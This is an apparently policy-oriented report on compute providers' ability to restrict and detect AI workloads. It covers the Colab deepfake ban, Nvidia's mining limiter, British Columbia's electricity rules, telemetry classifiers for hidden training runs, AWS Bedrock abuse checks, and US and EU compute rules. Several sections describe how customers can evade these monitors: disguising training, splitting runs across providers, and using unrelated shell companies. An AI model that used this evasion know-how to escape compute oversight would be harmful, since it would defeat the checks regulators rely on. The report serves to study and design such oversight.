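Deepfake creation is hard to recognise from the computation. A mining program has to run a particular published algorithm, but a model that swaps faces learns in much the same way as one that removes scratches from old photographs. The two models differ mainly in their training images and in what the user does with the result. A film studio that replaces an actor's face with the actor's consent is also creating a deepfake, and Google's wording makes no exception for this use.

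Google seems to have enforced its ban on deepfakes in Colab by looking for known software. TechRadar's *Google is cracking down hard on deepfakes* reported that some DeepFaceLab users saw a warning that they might be running disallowed code and could lose access to Colab. Other code did not trigger the warning, which suggested that Google was using a blacklist, according to The Paypers' *Google banks AI systems used to generate deepfakes on Colab*. Such a list would catch people who run a popular program unchanged but could miss someone who writes a new one.

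Google did not publicly explain the ban. TechRadar suggested that the reason might be practical rather than ethical, since people were using up free GPUs, and the developer of DeepFaceLab also doubted that Google had acted on ethical grounds. Free GPUs may not be the whole explanation, because a 2024 copy of Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* applies the ban to every machine that Google manages for Colab users. The Decoder had earlier described the ban as applying to Colab's free version, so either its report was too narrow or Google later widened the ban.

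The 2024 list also covers password cracking, file sharing through torrents and using several accounts to avoid limits, so it includes both kinds of computation and kinds of conduct. Google declined to say more about how it detects abuse, because "bad actors" would take advantage.

Google could introduce the ban by editing a help page, because Colab's terms of service refer users to the FAQ for restricted activities. But most Colab users are small, and Google had little to lose by offending those who made deepfakes. The case is better evidence that a provider will forbid an unwelcome AI workload than that it can detect one, and it has no bearing on whether Google would refuse a customer who wanted thousands of accelerators.

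### Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021 Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs, began selling gaming cards with a limiter that slowed Ethereum mining but did not affect games. Gamers had been struggling to buy cards while miners bought them in bulk, and the limiter was meant to make the cards less attractive to miners.

The restriction lasted less than two years. Miners found software that avoided the limit, and some called the limiter "pointless", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*. Ethereum's switch away from proof of work in September 2022 then removed the main reason to mine on GPUs.

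A month later, card owners noticed that the limiter was gone. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) describes one owner whose card mined twice as fast after an update to Nvidia's driver, the software that lets a computer use the card. Nvidia had not mentioned the change in the update's notes. TechPowerUp thought the company was trying to clear unsold stock.

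Nvidia was less able to restrict mining than a cloud provider is. It had already sold the cards, so it could not monitor their use or suspend anyone's account, and miners could experiment at home for as long as they liked. By contrast, a cloud customer who tries to hide mining risks losing access to the machines at any moment.

Customers would also try to bypass a limiter that slowed AI training, and they would have more money and engineers than most miners. Nvidia's failure suggests that a restriction on hardware the customer owns needs much stronger protection than a clause in a cloud contract does, because the cloud provider can enforce the clause by switching off the machine. Other limiters might still succeed, since a company could build stronger protection into the chip.

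Nvidia also had mixed incentives, since miners were customers. Once miners stopped buying and unsold cards piled up, the company had no commercial reason to keep the limit.

### Electricity for miners in British Columbia

British Columbia has gone further than any of these companies by refusing electricity to a class of computing. BC Hydro, the provincially owned utility, supplies about 95% of the province's power and normally has to serve anyone who meets its conditions. In December 2022 the provincial government suspended this duty for new cryptocurrency mining projects for 18 months. The suspension affected requests from 21 projects for a total of 11,700 gigawatt-hours a year, according to the Government of British Columbia (2024). That was more than twice the expected annual output of Site C, a large dam the province was building.

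The Government of British Columbia's *Direction to the British Columbia Utilities Commission Respecting Cryptocurrency Mining Projects* (2022) applied only to large mining projects. It covered those that would connect to high-voltage lines, and smaller ones that asked for at least 2.5 or 5 megawatts, depending on the line. Someone with a few mining machines in a garage was unaffected. The direction does not define mining, but at this scale there was little doubt about which companies it covered. It also identified four projects by the dates of their agreements with BC Hydro.

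Two of those projects belonged to Conifex, a forestry company that planned to build computing centres of 150 megawatts each. Conifex went to court, arguing that a utility must serve its customers without "undue discrimination" and therefore can't turn one away because of what it will do with the electricity. Older Canadian cases gave this argument some support. In 1907 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against a city that charged distilleries more for water than it charged other customers, and in 1951 an Ontario court struck down by-laws that cut off the water to a rendering plant because of its emissions.

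A judge rejected Conifex's case in February 2024, and the province's Court of Appeal agreed a year later. Riley (2025), in *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)*, gave the appeal court's reasons. The law allowed the province to treat groups of customers differently if they used electricity differently and this affected costs. Miners run their machines almost constantly and need enormous amounts of power. At 95% use, Conifex's two sites would have consumed

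300 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.95 ≈ 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year,

more than twice as much as BC Hydro's largest customer site. The older cases did not help Conifex, because none of them involved a justification based on cost.

Riley also accepted the broader argument that the provincial cabinet could order the utilities regulator to discriminate in this way for reasons of energy policy, even if the regulator could not have done so on its own. The decision therefore did not rest only on the physical demands of mining. The court's role was to decide whether the cabinet had acted within its powers, and it did not consider whether the suspension was wise.

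Most cloud providers have no comparable duty to serve everyone, so they do not ordinarily need to show that a banned workload imposes unusual costs. The case matters more to governments that might restrict AI through a utility. A government relying on Riley's narrower argument could cite the power that large AI sites use, but the models' danger would be irrelevant.

The suspension has since become permanent. In 2024 the judge thought that a complete moratorium, unlike a pause, would require new legislation. In May 2024 the legislature gave the cabinet explicit power over electricity for mining, and the cabinet extended the suspension to December 2025 (Government of British Columbia, *Electrical Connections for Cryptocurrency Mining*). In October 2025 the government announced a permanent ban on new connections (Government of British Columbia, 2025). The amended *Cryptocurrency Power Regulation*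 (Government of British Columbia, 2024) has no end date and keeps the minimum sizes.

Other provinces chose different rules. Manitoba suspended new connections for miners in November 2022. Quebec suspended them in 2019 but later let miners connect at higher rates, with a cap on the total power available to them.

### From mining to AI

An obvious way around a rule based on how a customer uses electricity is to propose a different use. Conifex did this in May 2024, when it told BC Hydro that it would rent its proposed sites to AI companies instead of mining. It argued that its requests for power could go ahead unchanged because the sites would need the same connections. Riley left the utilities regulator to decide whether the projects could return to their places in the queue.

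The province soon restricted AI as well. In November 2025 it passed a law that allows it to ration electricity for data centres. The Government of British Columbia's *Data Centre Facility and Hydrogen Production Facility Power Supply Regulation* (2026), issued in January, lets BC Hydro make only 300 megawatts of new capacity available to AI data centres over two years, plus whatever remains of a separate 100 megawatts set aside for conventional ones. Companies that want 10 megawatts or more have to compete for it.

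A single request may not exceed 145 megawatts. Conifex's two sites, at 150 megawatts each, would both have exceeded that limit, and together they would have used the whole AI allowance.

The province's reasons were economic. The Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* (2026) states that AI and data centres offer British Columbians limited benefits compared with electrifying traditional industries such as oil and gas. According to Bloomberg Government's *Canadian Province Moves to Limit AI Power Use, Ban Crypto Mining* (2025), the energy ministry expected mines and gas facilities to provide more jobs and revenue. The province exempted these industries from the competition (Government of British Columbia, 2026). It still wants some AI data centres, partly to keep Canadian data in Canada, which may be why it rationed their power instead of banning them,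 as it did new miners.

The regulation is one of the few rules that define AI computing as a class. It defines an AI data centre as one that uses at least 10% of its electricity for AI tasks, storing and processing the related data, or the supporting equipment. The definition doesn't distinguish training from inference. A site that mainly stores files can qualify if it also uses a tenth of its electricity to run a chatbot.

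In practice, the class depends on what the applicant declares. BC Hydro's *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026) says companies must state a data centre's purpose when they apply, even if they don't yet know the final mix of AI and conventional computing. If a building contains both an AI data centre and a vertical farm, the applicant works out how much power each needs, and only the data centre's share counts. The regulation has no procedure for checking later what the servers are running, although BC Hydro could put one in its contracts.

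The rules on size rely less on what the applicant says. A company can't divide one project into phases of less than 10 megawatts to avoid the competition, though it can apply separately for a small project at another site. BC Hydro also may not supply extra power to another utility that would resell it to a large data centre or a miner. This ban on resale resembles the clauses that make cloud customers responsible for the people who use their machines.

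BC Hydro opened the competition on 30 January 2026 and planned to notify applicants of the results in mid-September, according to its *Emerging industries connections*. Successful companies pay at least 10% more than the standard rate and have to cut their use when BC Hydro asks.

BC Hydro can't use this process to judge whether an AI project is safe. Under the regulation, it may consider only costs, economic and environmental effects, benefits to First Nations, the country where the operator is incorporated and the protection of data from disclosure abroad. It can't consider a developer's safety record or whether a training run has official approval.

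The megawatt limits do not stop very large training runs either. Suppose each accelerator needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, and works at the speed assumed earlier. A site just under 10 megawatts, which would not have to compete for power, could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 14 months. A site with the maximum of 145 megawatts could do it in a month.

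## Can a provider recognise a large or hazardous AI workload?

A provider can tell from its billing records which customers have rented enough chips for a very large training run. Confirming that the chips are training a model is harder, although researchers have had good results on small machines. Neither kind of evidence shows what a model is for, so a provider could easily miss a small but dangerous workload.

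### Counting operations

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has run or could have run. The simplest method uses the earlier formula for a training run, which multiplies the number of chips, the rental time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation, the fraction of that speed the customer achieves. The provider can take the number of chips and the rental time from its billing records and the peak speed from the manufacturer, but it has to assume or measure the utilisation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give AI developers the same formula for estimating the compute used in their own training runs.

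Suppose a customer wants to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days on H100s, a common Nvidia accelerator, at 34% utilisation. For the fastest version of the chip, Nvidia lists a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but marks the figure with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a page for users of its computing cluster, explains that the starred figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. Without the shortcut the peak is half as high, about 989 trillion, which is also the figure the Commission uses. The customer therefore needs

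10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 7,776,000 seconds) ≈ 38,000 chips.

Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 H100s for the same threshold, time and utilisation, but do not state the peak speed they used. Their estimate implies about 630 trillion operations a second per chip, which is slower than any version of the H100 that Nvidia or the university lists, so 38,000 fits the specifications better.

Other reasonable assumptions move the answer just as much:

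| Change to the example | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| None | 38,000 |
| 50% utilisation | 26,000 |
| 100% utilisation | 13,000 |
| Slower PCIe version of the chip | 50,000 |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | 19,000 |
| 180 days instead of 90 | 19,000 |
| Threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶ | 3,800 |

The row for 100% utilisation gives the provider a safe lower limit, because nobody trains a large model at that rate. A customer with fewer than 13,000 H100s can't reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days with 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic, which uses shorter and less precise numbers, the limit falls to about 6,500. The lower figure matters because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and the provider can't tell from a bill which arithmetic a customer is using.

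A provider could therefore ignore customers below the limit and look more closely at the rest. Heim and colleagues expect few customers of any one provider to have enough chips for the largest runs. For those few, the provider can replace the assumed utilisation with measurements, such as the chips' operation counts or the flow of data to and from their memory. It can also measure power without access to the customer's software. But power doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations, so the provider would have to calibrate the estimate for each type of chip.

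The developer can estimate the total in another way. For many language models,

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and the tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. The model first processes each token in a "forward pass", which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A "backward pass", which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would need roughly 10²⁶ FLOP.

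Providers can't normally see either number, but they or a regulator could ask for both and compare the two estimates. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a report for the European Commission's research centre, that the estimates can differ by a factor of two even when everyone is honest. They would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of a breach. This check could expose a developer who hid most of a run, but not one who reported 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP after using 1.2 × 10²⁶. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure.

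A customer's total computing, even if billed accurately, can also be higher or lower than the total for a model it trains. It is an upper limit on any single run on the provider's machines, because the customer may have used some of the time for experiments, testing or serving a finished model. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers need not count tests of a model or failed experiments whose results they discard. But they must count the computing that went into any existing model whose weights they build on, and the provider may not know about that computing if it happened elsewhere.

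### Telling training from other work

A customer with 38,000 H100s may be serving a popular chatbot rather than training a model. Telemetry can help the provider tell the two apart. Heim and colleagues expect a very large training run to keep tens of thousands of accelerators busy at a fairly constant rate, with the chips exchanging data in regular patterns and sending little to the outside world. A chatbot's servers constantly receive questions and send answers, and are usually busier at some times of day than others.

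The most thorough public test is *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, which Rahman and Tajdari presented in 2026. They used nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs provide without slowing the customer's work. The readings cover chip activity, memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data moving to and from the rest of the computer. None of them reveals the customer's code or data.

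The researchers recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to data-centre accelerators. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as rendering, scientific simulation and mining. The researchers split the recordings into windows, typically of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 statistics for each window. Some statistics described the average level of a reading and others how it changed, such as whether the power draw rose and fell at regular intervals.

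They then trained a random forest, the same kind of classifier that Gangwal and colleagues had used to detect mining, to decide whether a GPU was training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time, recognising 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of everything else. Windows of five seconds gave almost the same accuracy. The classifier also worked on types of GPU missing from its training data, provided that it had examples from the other eight. This is a practical advantage over Gangwal and colleagues' classifier, which failed on a new processor.

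Training is recognisable partly because of the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference with the same model. A customer can spread out this extra work but can't train the model without it.

The researchers also compared how many operations different programs performed for each byte of data they moved. This measure alone could not reliably identify training, because 101 of 286 non-training set-ups fell within the range typical of training. The classifier needed data on how the readings changed over time to tell such cases apart.

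A provider would probably score below 98.2% at present. The researchers tested at most eight GPUs in one machine, not a cluster of thousands, and left out some common data-centre work, including inference for many users at once. A large run might be easier to recognise because its chips have to communicate so much. The eight-GPU results suggest this, and Rahman and Tajdari note that Patel and colleagues (2023) found different power patterns for training and inference across Microsoft's cloud. But nobody has published a comparable test at 10²⁶ FLOP. When people who knew how the classifier worked disguised training in ways it hadn't been trained on, it detected 43–87% of the disguised training.

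### How many flags would be wrong

Even if a provider achieved the same error rates in practice, most of its flags could be wrong. Suppose customers have declared 10,000 GPU jobs to be something other than training, and 10 of these declarations are false. If the classifier makes one decision per job, the provider gets

- 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10 correct flags
- 9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306 wrong flags.

About 97% of the flags would be wrong, for the same reason as with the mining-traffic classifier. The 306 customers flagged wrongly might include a film studio and a weather service, and the provider would have no quick way to tell them from the 10 flagged correctly.

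Compute accounting greatly reduces the number of wrong flags because it lets the provider rule out small jobs. If only 200 of the 10,000 jobs are large enough to matter, and all 10 hidden training runs are among them, the provider gets about 10 correct flags and 190 × 0.0306 ≈ 6 wrong ones. An engineer could call all 16 customers in a day or two.

A provider could also combine many windows before classifying a job. A 90-day job contains 259,200 windows of 30 seconds. If each window had an independent 3.06% chance of a false alarm, a job that did no training would set off about 7,900 false alarms. The provider could remove nearly all of these random errors by ignoring any job flagged in fewer than half its windows. This would not help if a particular kind of inference consistently resembled training, because the same mistake would recur for the whole 90 days. The published error rates don't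 show whether random or consistent errors are more common.

The accuracy a provider needs depends on what it does after flagging a workload. Heim and colleagues worry that even a 5% error rate may be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. A provider would also need far better evidence to shut down a cluster mid-run than to ask the customer a question. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier produces a probability, so a provider could set a lower threshold for questioning a customer than for reporting them or shutting down their cluster.

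### When the readings or the categories fail

These methods assume that the telemetry is genuine. That is reasonable on an ordinary virtual machine, but a customer who rents a bare-metal server controls all its software and could supply false readings.

The provider still owns the building and can measure the electricity directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured GPU activity with a Rogowski probe, a coil that fits around a cable and senses changes in the current. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy when tested on AI models absent from its training data. The step in which the software updates the model's weights made training especially recognisable.

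Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, which would produce an enormous amount of data across a large cluster. But most of the useful signal from AI work was below about 20,000 cycles a second, so a slower and presumably cheaper sensor might be enough. A provider would still have to install the probes, whereas it can already read Nvidia's telemetry, and it would face the same problem of false flags when training is rare.

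Training and inference are also becoming less distinct, which makes workloads harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model's attempts at a task are inference, and only the updates to its weights are training in the narrow sense. Developers also use finished models to write training data for new ones. The European Commission counts the computing used to generate this data towards the new model's total unless the data is publicly accessible, and it includes the computing for samples the developer discards.

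A classifier could therefore correctly label most of a cluster's work as inference while the customer used the results to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. A provider would then have to rely more on size and ask every customer with enough chips what it was doing, including those that only served models.

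### Runs split across providers

A customer could stay below a threshold by dividing a run among several providers. If five of them each supplied 7,600 H100s for the 90-day run above, each would count about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a rule that applied at 10²⁶ would not affect any of them. The customer could also train a model partly in one place and then continue elsewhere. Banks face a similar problem with people who break up a large payment to avoid a reporting limit, a practice known as structuring.

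*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a method in which each provider first compares a job with three limits, on total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. If the job exceeds all three, the provider classes it as training. If it exceeds one or two, the provider classes it as potential training and can investigate. The provider does not consider jobs below all three limits any further, unless the customer has declared them as training.

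The limit for total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, because the provider may see only part of a run. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for a threshold of 10²⁶. Each of the five providers in the example would then notice its share, which is 20 times that limit.

The second step is to group jobs belonging to the same customer. Jobs that follow one another could be stages of a single run, so their operations count together. Jobs that run at the same time count together if they exchange a lot of data, since the parts of a model in training normally have to share updates. If the combined total or the combined speed is too high, the customer's work goes to an inspector.

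The limit on speed should catch anyone who trains a model slowly to stay below the other limits. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a leading model would take at least three or four years to train, by which time it would be out of date. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in three years is equivalent to about 3,100 H100s at 34% utilisation. Many legitimate companies could exceed this, for instance by running a busy AI service, so inspectors might have much more work than one would expect from the 10²⁶ threshold.

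Seferis and Fist accept these extra inspections because they would rather check a harmless job than miss a dangerous one, and they assume that few companies can afford such large amounts of computing. Their approach is reasonable if an inspection is a short exchange of emails, but it would be much less attractive to a provider if each inspection delayed a customer's work or required access to the customer's code.

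Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical", but they argue this from a list of assumptions and did not test the method on real workloads. They assume, among other things, that fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs, that providers verify who their customers are, and that providers share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body. Providers already collect most of the measurements, but Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the sharing is only partly in place and that the main obstacles to it are political.

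The identity checks may be the weakest point. The method groups jobs by customer, so it can miss a training run split among companies that appear unrelated. Charles Parks used several companies to mine cryptocurrency, and someone planning a secret training run would have far more money to set up such companies. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could investigate who ultimately owns or controls their largest customers, as banks do for high-risk clients. Each investigation is expensive, but a few dozen would be feasible.

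Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a leading model almost independently, with hardly any exchange of data. Researchers have already reduced this communication about 500-fold for models with up to a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist doubt that this is enough to hide a large run, since even a thousandth of the usual traffic would be noticeable and would recur at regular intervals. The experiments they cite used only four servers with eight accelerators each, so it is unclear whether the technique would work for a leading model. Erben and colleagues, who consider splitting more generally, are less confident. They warn that a sufficiently motivated developer might evade checks by dividing its work among providers.

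### A small biology model

A provider cannot recognise some dangerous workloads from their size and type alone. Suppose a company trains a model on protein sequences using 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold above. At 34% utilisation, this takes about 115 H100s for 30 days.

Many ordinary models take about as much compute to train as the protein model. The European Commission's examples include an image generator with a billion parameters that took about 10²³ FLOP, and a language model with 600 million parameters that took slightly more. A provider looking for the protein model by its training compute would also have to investigate everyone training a small chatbot or image generator.

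Telemetry would not help a provider much in finding hazardous workloads. Biologists write a protein's chain of amino acids as a string of letters, and a program that learns from strings of words can often learn from these strings too. The GPUs would do much the same arithmetic whether the model was trained on text or proteins, so a good classifier could detect that a customer was training a model but would struggle to tell which kind.

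The provider would have to know what was in the training data. If it could look, it could probably recognise millions of protein sequences easily, so it could enforce a rule covering all models trained mainly on biological data. That would be a workload-class ban or a prior-approval rule in the sense used for mining, since it would apply to everyone, including vaccine developers. A rule against models *for making pathogens* would be much harder to enforce, because a researcher designing a vaccine and someone planning an attack may need some of the same data.

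Mining is much easier to judge than AI training. Once a provider has recognised a mining program, it knows enough to apply the rule, because the program's purpose is to mine. A provider can recognise a training program and still not know what the model will do.

### A model used for hacking

Inference can be even harder to notice. Rahman and Tajdari ran models with up to 671 billion parameters on machines with at most eight GPUs. A criminal could rent one such machine and use a capable model with freely downloadable weights to look for flaws in other people's software, and to the provider this would look like any other customer running inference on eight GPUs.

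A software company using the same model to find flaws in its own products would produce the same telemetry. Even the text going into the model might look similar, just as security tests on AWS often looked like real attacks. Whether the work is harmful depends on whether the software's owner has agreed to it, which isn't recorded on the machine.

If the customer used the rented machine to break into other systems, the provider might notice the attack in its network traffic, and the ordinary rules against attacking other people's systems would apply. But the customer could run the model on the rented machine and carry out its suggestions from another network, in which case the provider would see only inference.

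Size limits don't help, because the provider would have to restrict machines that thousands of legitimate customers use. The volume of inference shows how many copies of a model a customer could be running and how fast. That might help the provider recognise a very large automated campaign, but some kinds of harm need only one machine.

### Asking customers and checking the answers

The cheapest way to find out what a workload is for is to ask. Heim and colleagues suggest a procedure for the largest jobs:

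1. The provider lists the types and sizes of cluster that could efficiently train a leading model. Most providers would have only a few.
2. It runs known workloads on these clusters, records the telemetry and sets limits or trains a classifier.
3. It verifies the identity of anyone who wants to use such a cluster and asks what the cluster is for.
4. It compares the answer with the telemetry and investigates if they don't match or if the classifier is unsure.

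This could expose a customer who claimed to be forecasting the weather while training a language model, but not one who declared a harmless protein model and trained a dangerous one, because the telemetry would be consistent with either. A provider may also accept a plausible story, as one did with Parks.

If a customer made a false declaration, the provider could still act on it later without proving that the model was dangerous. Honest customers would also identify themselves, as they did under AWS's old approval rule for security tests, so the provider could spend its time on the others.

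Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove some of what they declare. The processor can hash the software it loads into its protected memory and sign the hash with a secret key built into the chip. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature to confirm which program ran. A developer could use this to show that it had trained on a particular dataset or run a required safety test, without handing over its data or model.

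Some of the necessary hardware already exists. Nvidia describes the H100 as the first accelerator with confidential computing built in, and several Intel and AMD processors also support it. But Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these kinds of proof in commercial use. Researchers had made less progress with proofs about training than with proofs about tests of finished models. Choi and colleagues' 2023 method for verifying training data, for example, still required the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier.

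With such a proof, the chip can confirm that a model learned from file A and not from file B, but a biologist would still have to decide whether file A is dangerous. If the developer won't show the file to the provider, the two would need a third party they both trust to examine it.

Proving that something did not happen is harder still. A developer could prove that it had trained a harmless model on some of its chips while using others for something else. One proposed solution is to combine confidential hardware with compute accounting. If the developer can account for all the computing its chips had time to do, they had no time for a hidden run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design for chips that could support such claims, but notes that the design is at an early stage.

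Confidential computing already makes the job of Google's mining scanner harder, and it would do the same for a provider trying to recognise AI workloads unless customers proved certain facts about their work. The provider could still estimate a workload's size from the number of chips rented and the power they drew, but it could no longer read the code when something looked suspicious. For very large clusters, a provider could reasonably offer confidential computing only to customers who agreed to supply such proofs.

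### Reading what people ask a model

Providers can learn much more about a workload's purpose when they run the model themselves. On Amazon Bedrock, customers send text or images to models that AWS hosts and receive the output. Every request passes through AWS's software, unlike the work a customer runs on a rented bare GPU.

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company keeps all inputs and outputs of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days and automatically checks them for violations of its own rules or the developer's. AWS staff may read whatever the check flags. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and some customers can ask it to keep nothing. Certain large customers of the two Anthropic models are also exempt from storage until the end of 2026.

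From 9 June, the AWS service terms required customers of certain Anthropic models to let AWS transfer their content to Anthropic for abuse detection, according to ConductAtlas. AWS removed this clause on 1 September, according to a later ConductAtlas comparison, and now says that it doesn't share the stored content with the models' developers. The developers still have some influence over the checks, because some of them make human review by AWS a condition of access to their models, according to AWS.

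If AWS finds a possible violation, it may email the customer to ask what they are using Bedrock for. It may suspend customers who break the rules or don't reply. AWS can see the actual requests when it asks about their purpose, so it is in a much better position than a provider that has only a customer's declaration and a graph of power use.

In the hacking example, AWS might see a customer asking a model to break into a named company's network, and could ask for evidence that the company had agreed to a test. In the biology example, it might see someone asking for help with a dangerous pathogen. Unlike a mining ban, these checks on content and conduct can allow most uses of a model and forbid a few.

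This reduces customers' privacy. A hospital or law firm may not want AWS to keep its requests for a month, even if no person ever reads them. The exemptions for some customers suggest that AWS and the developers take this objection seriously. But an intruder who took over an exempt customer's account might also benefit, because the intruder's requests would not be stored either.

AWS has begun to apply similar checks beyond Bedrock. When customers deploy models from Amazon's Nova Forge on SageMaker, its service for building and running AI models, automated classifiers look for harmful content, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. No person at AWS reads these inputs or outputs. A provider can therefore attach content checks to a model that a customer deploys, at least when the provider supplied the technology behind it.

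AWS does not give error rates for any of these checks, so outsiders can't tell how many dangerous requests they miss or how many security researchers they flag. The checks also don't cover a customer who rents ordinary GPUs and installs a downloaded model. *Beyond Training* (2026) looks at 20 ways of monitoring and controlling inference and finds that commercial platforms already offer many of them, but that these methods work less well against skilled people who don't cooperate and against models that people run on their own machines.

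## Does any law make providers refuse unapproved AI training?

No general law in the United States or the European Union requires compute providers to refuse unapproved AI training runs. The nearest equivalent is a US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires foreign data centres to get a licence before they use advanced American chips to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The requirement depends mainly on who the customer is, since an Indian company could train the same model on the same machines without that licence.

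A law can make a provider identify its customers, report some of them to the government, or refuse to serve some of them until they have permission. Only a duty to refuse works like the mining ban, because the other two duties let the training continue. However, a government would probably need those two before it could expect providers to refuse the right customers.

| Instrument | Duty | Who has the duty | Status in December 2026 |
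|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Report | Developers of very large models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US draft rule on cloud services, January 2024 | Identify and report | American compute providers with foreign customers | Still a draft in autumn 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Report | Developers of very large models | In force |
| US guidance on AI training, May 2025 | Refuse without a licence, given certain knowledge | Chip exporters, foreign data centres and Americans who help them | Guidance on existing export law |
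| US rule on chip sales to China, January 2026 | Identify | Buyers in China | In force |
| US rule on remote access, November 2026 | Identify, and refuse without a licence | Foreign data centres and their chip suppliers | In force, open to comment |
| Remote Access Security Act | None directly, but the Commerce Department could create them | Anyone giving foreigners remote access to controlled chips | Passed the House, not law |
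| Cloud Security Act | None, since reporting would be voluntary | Cloud providers | Introduced in June 2026 |

### Reporting large training runs

The United States briefly required developers to report large AI training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and describe their cybersecurity and risk management, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP, the amount of compute used to train the small protein model in the previous section. Developers did not need permission to train, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

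The order also told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained models with potential for malicious use, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in a Harvard law journal. The department proposed a rule in January 2024. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, phone numbers, internet addresses and means of payment.

Deciding which runs to report would have been much harder. The draft covered large models that could help with cyberattacks or related activities, such as tricking people into revealing passwords. Providers can't see such capabilities in telemetry, and Lu objects that the draft did not say how anyone would determine whether a model had them. A provider might have had to examine the customer's training data to find out whether it had to report the run.

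Nearly two years later, Lu still called the rule a draft. By then Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders it was based on. The other dates from Trump's first term, so the department may still have the authority to finish part of the rule.

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that included due diligence and testing requirements for models above a compute threshold. The governor vetoed it.

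The EU's AI Act also sets a threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer whose model reaches it must notify the European Commission and meet stricter safety requirements, but doesn't need the Commission's approval before training. The Act calls developers "providers", but these duties don't apply to a company that only rents out the machines.

According to Lu, China may also be considering rules based on compute. The Chinese requirements in Sinnet's cloud terms, described earlier, are not based on compute.

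### Training for weapons or military intelligence

For years, US export controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was outside its regulations. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

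In May 2025 BIS warned that some of this business may nevertheless need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers three activities:

- exporting advanced chips to anyone, including a foreign cloud provider
- changing the use or user of chips that a foreign cloud provider already has
- providing support, or performing any contract, service or employment, as a "U.S. person".

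Under the statement, any of these needs a licence only if the person responsible has "knowledge" of two facts. The first is that the chips will be used to train AI models for a party headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Americans who provide services need only know that their work "may assist" such training. The second is that the model will be used by or for military intelligence, or in weapons of mass destruction.

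"Knowledge" in export law includes having reason to know, according to A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*, and being aware that something is highly probable, according to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement*. BIS adds that companies may not "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence. So a provider that deliberately avoided asking a Chinese weapons laboratory about its plans could still be liable.

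A data centre in Malaysia might rent American chips to three Chinese customers. The first is an online shop training a model to write product descriptions. The provider knows that the shop is Chinese but knows of no military-intelligence use, so it does not need a licence under the statement. The second is a contractor that says in its paperwork that its model will analyse intercepted messages for a military intelligence agency, so the provider knows about the military-intelligence use too. The third is a university that does some military research and says only that it is training a language model. In that case, the provider would have to judge whether a military-intelligence use is highly probable, and BIS expects it to investigate warning signs before it decides.

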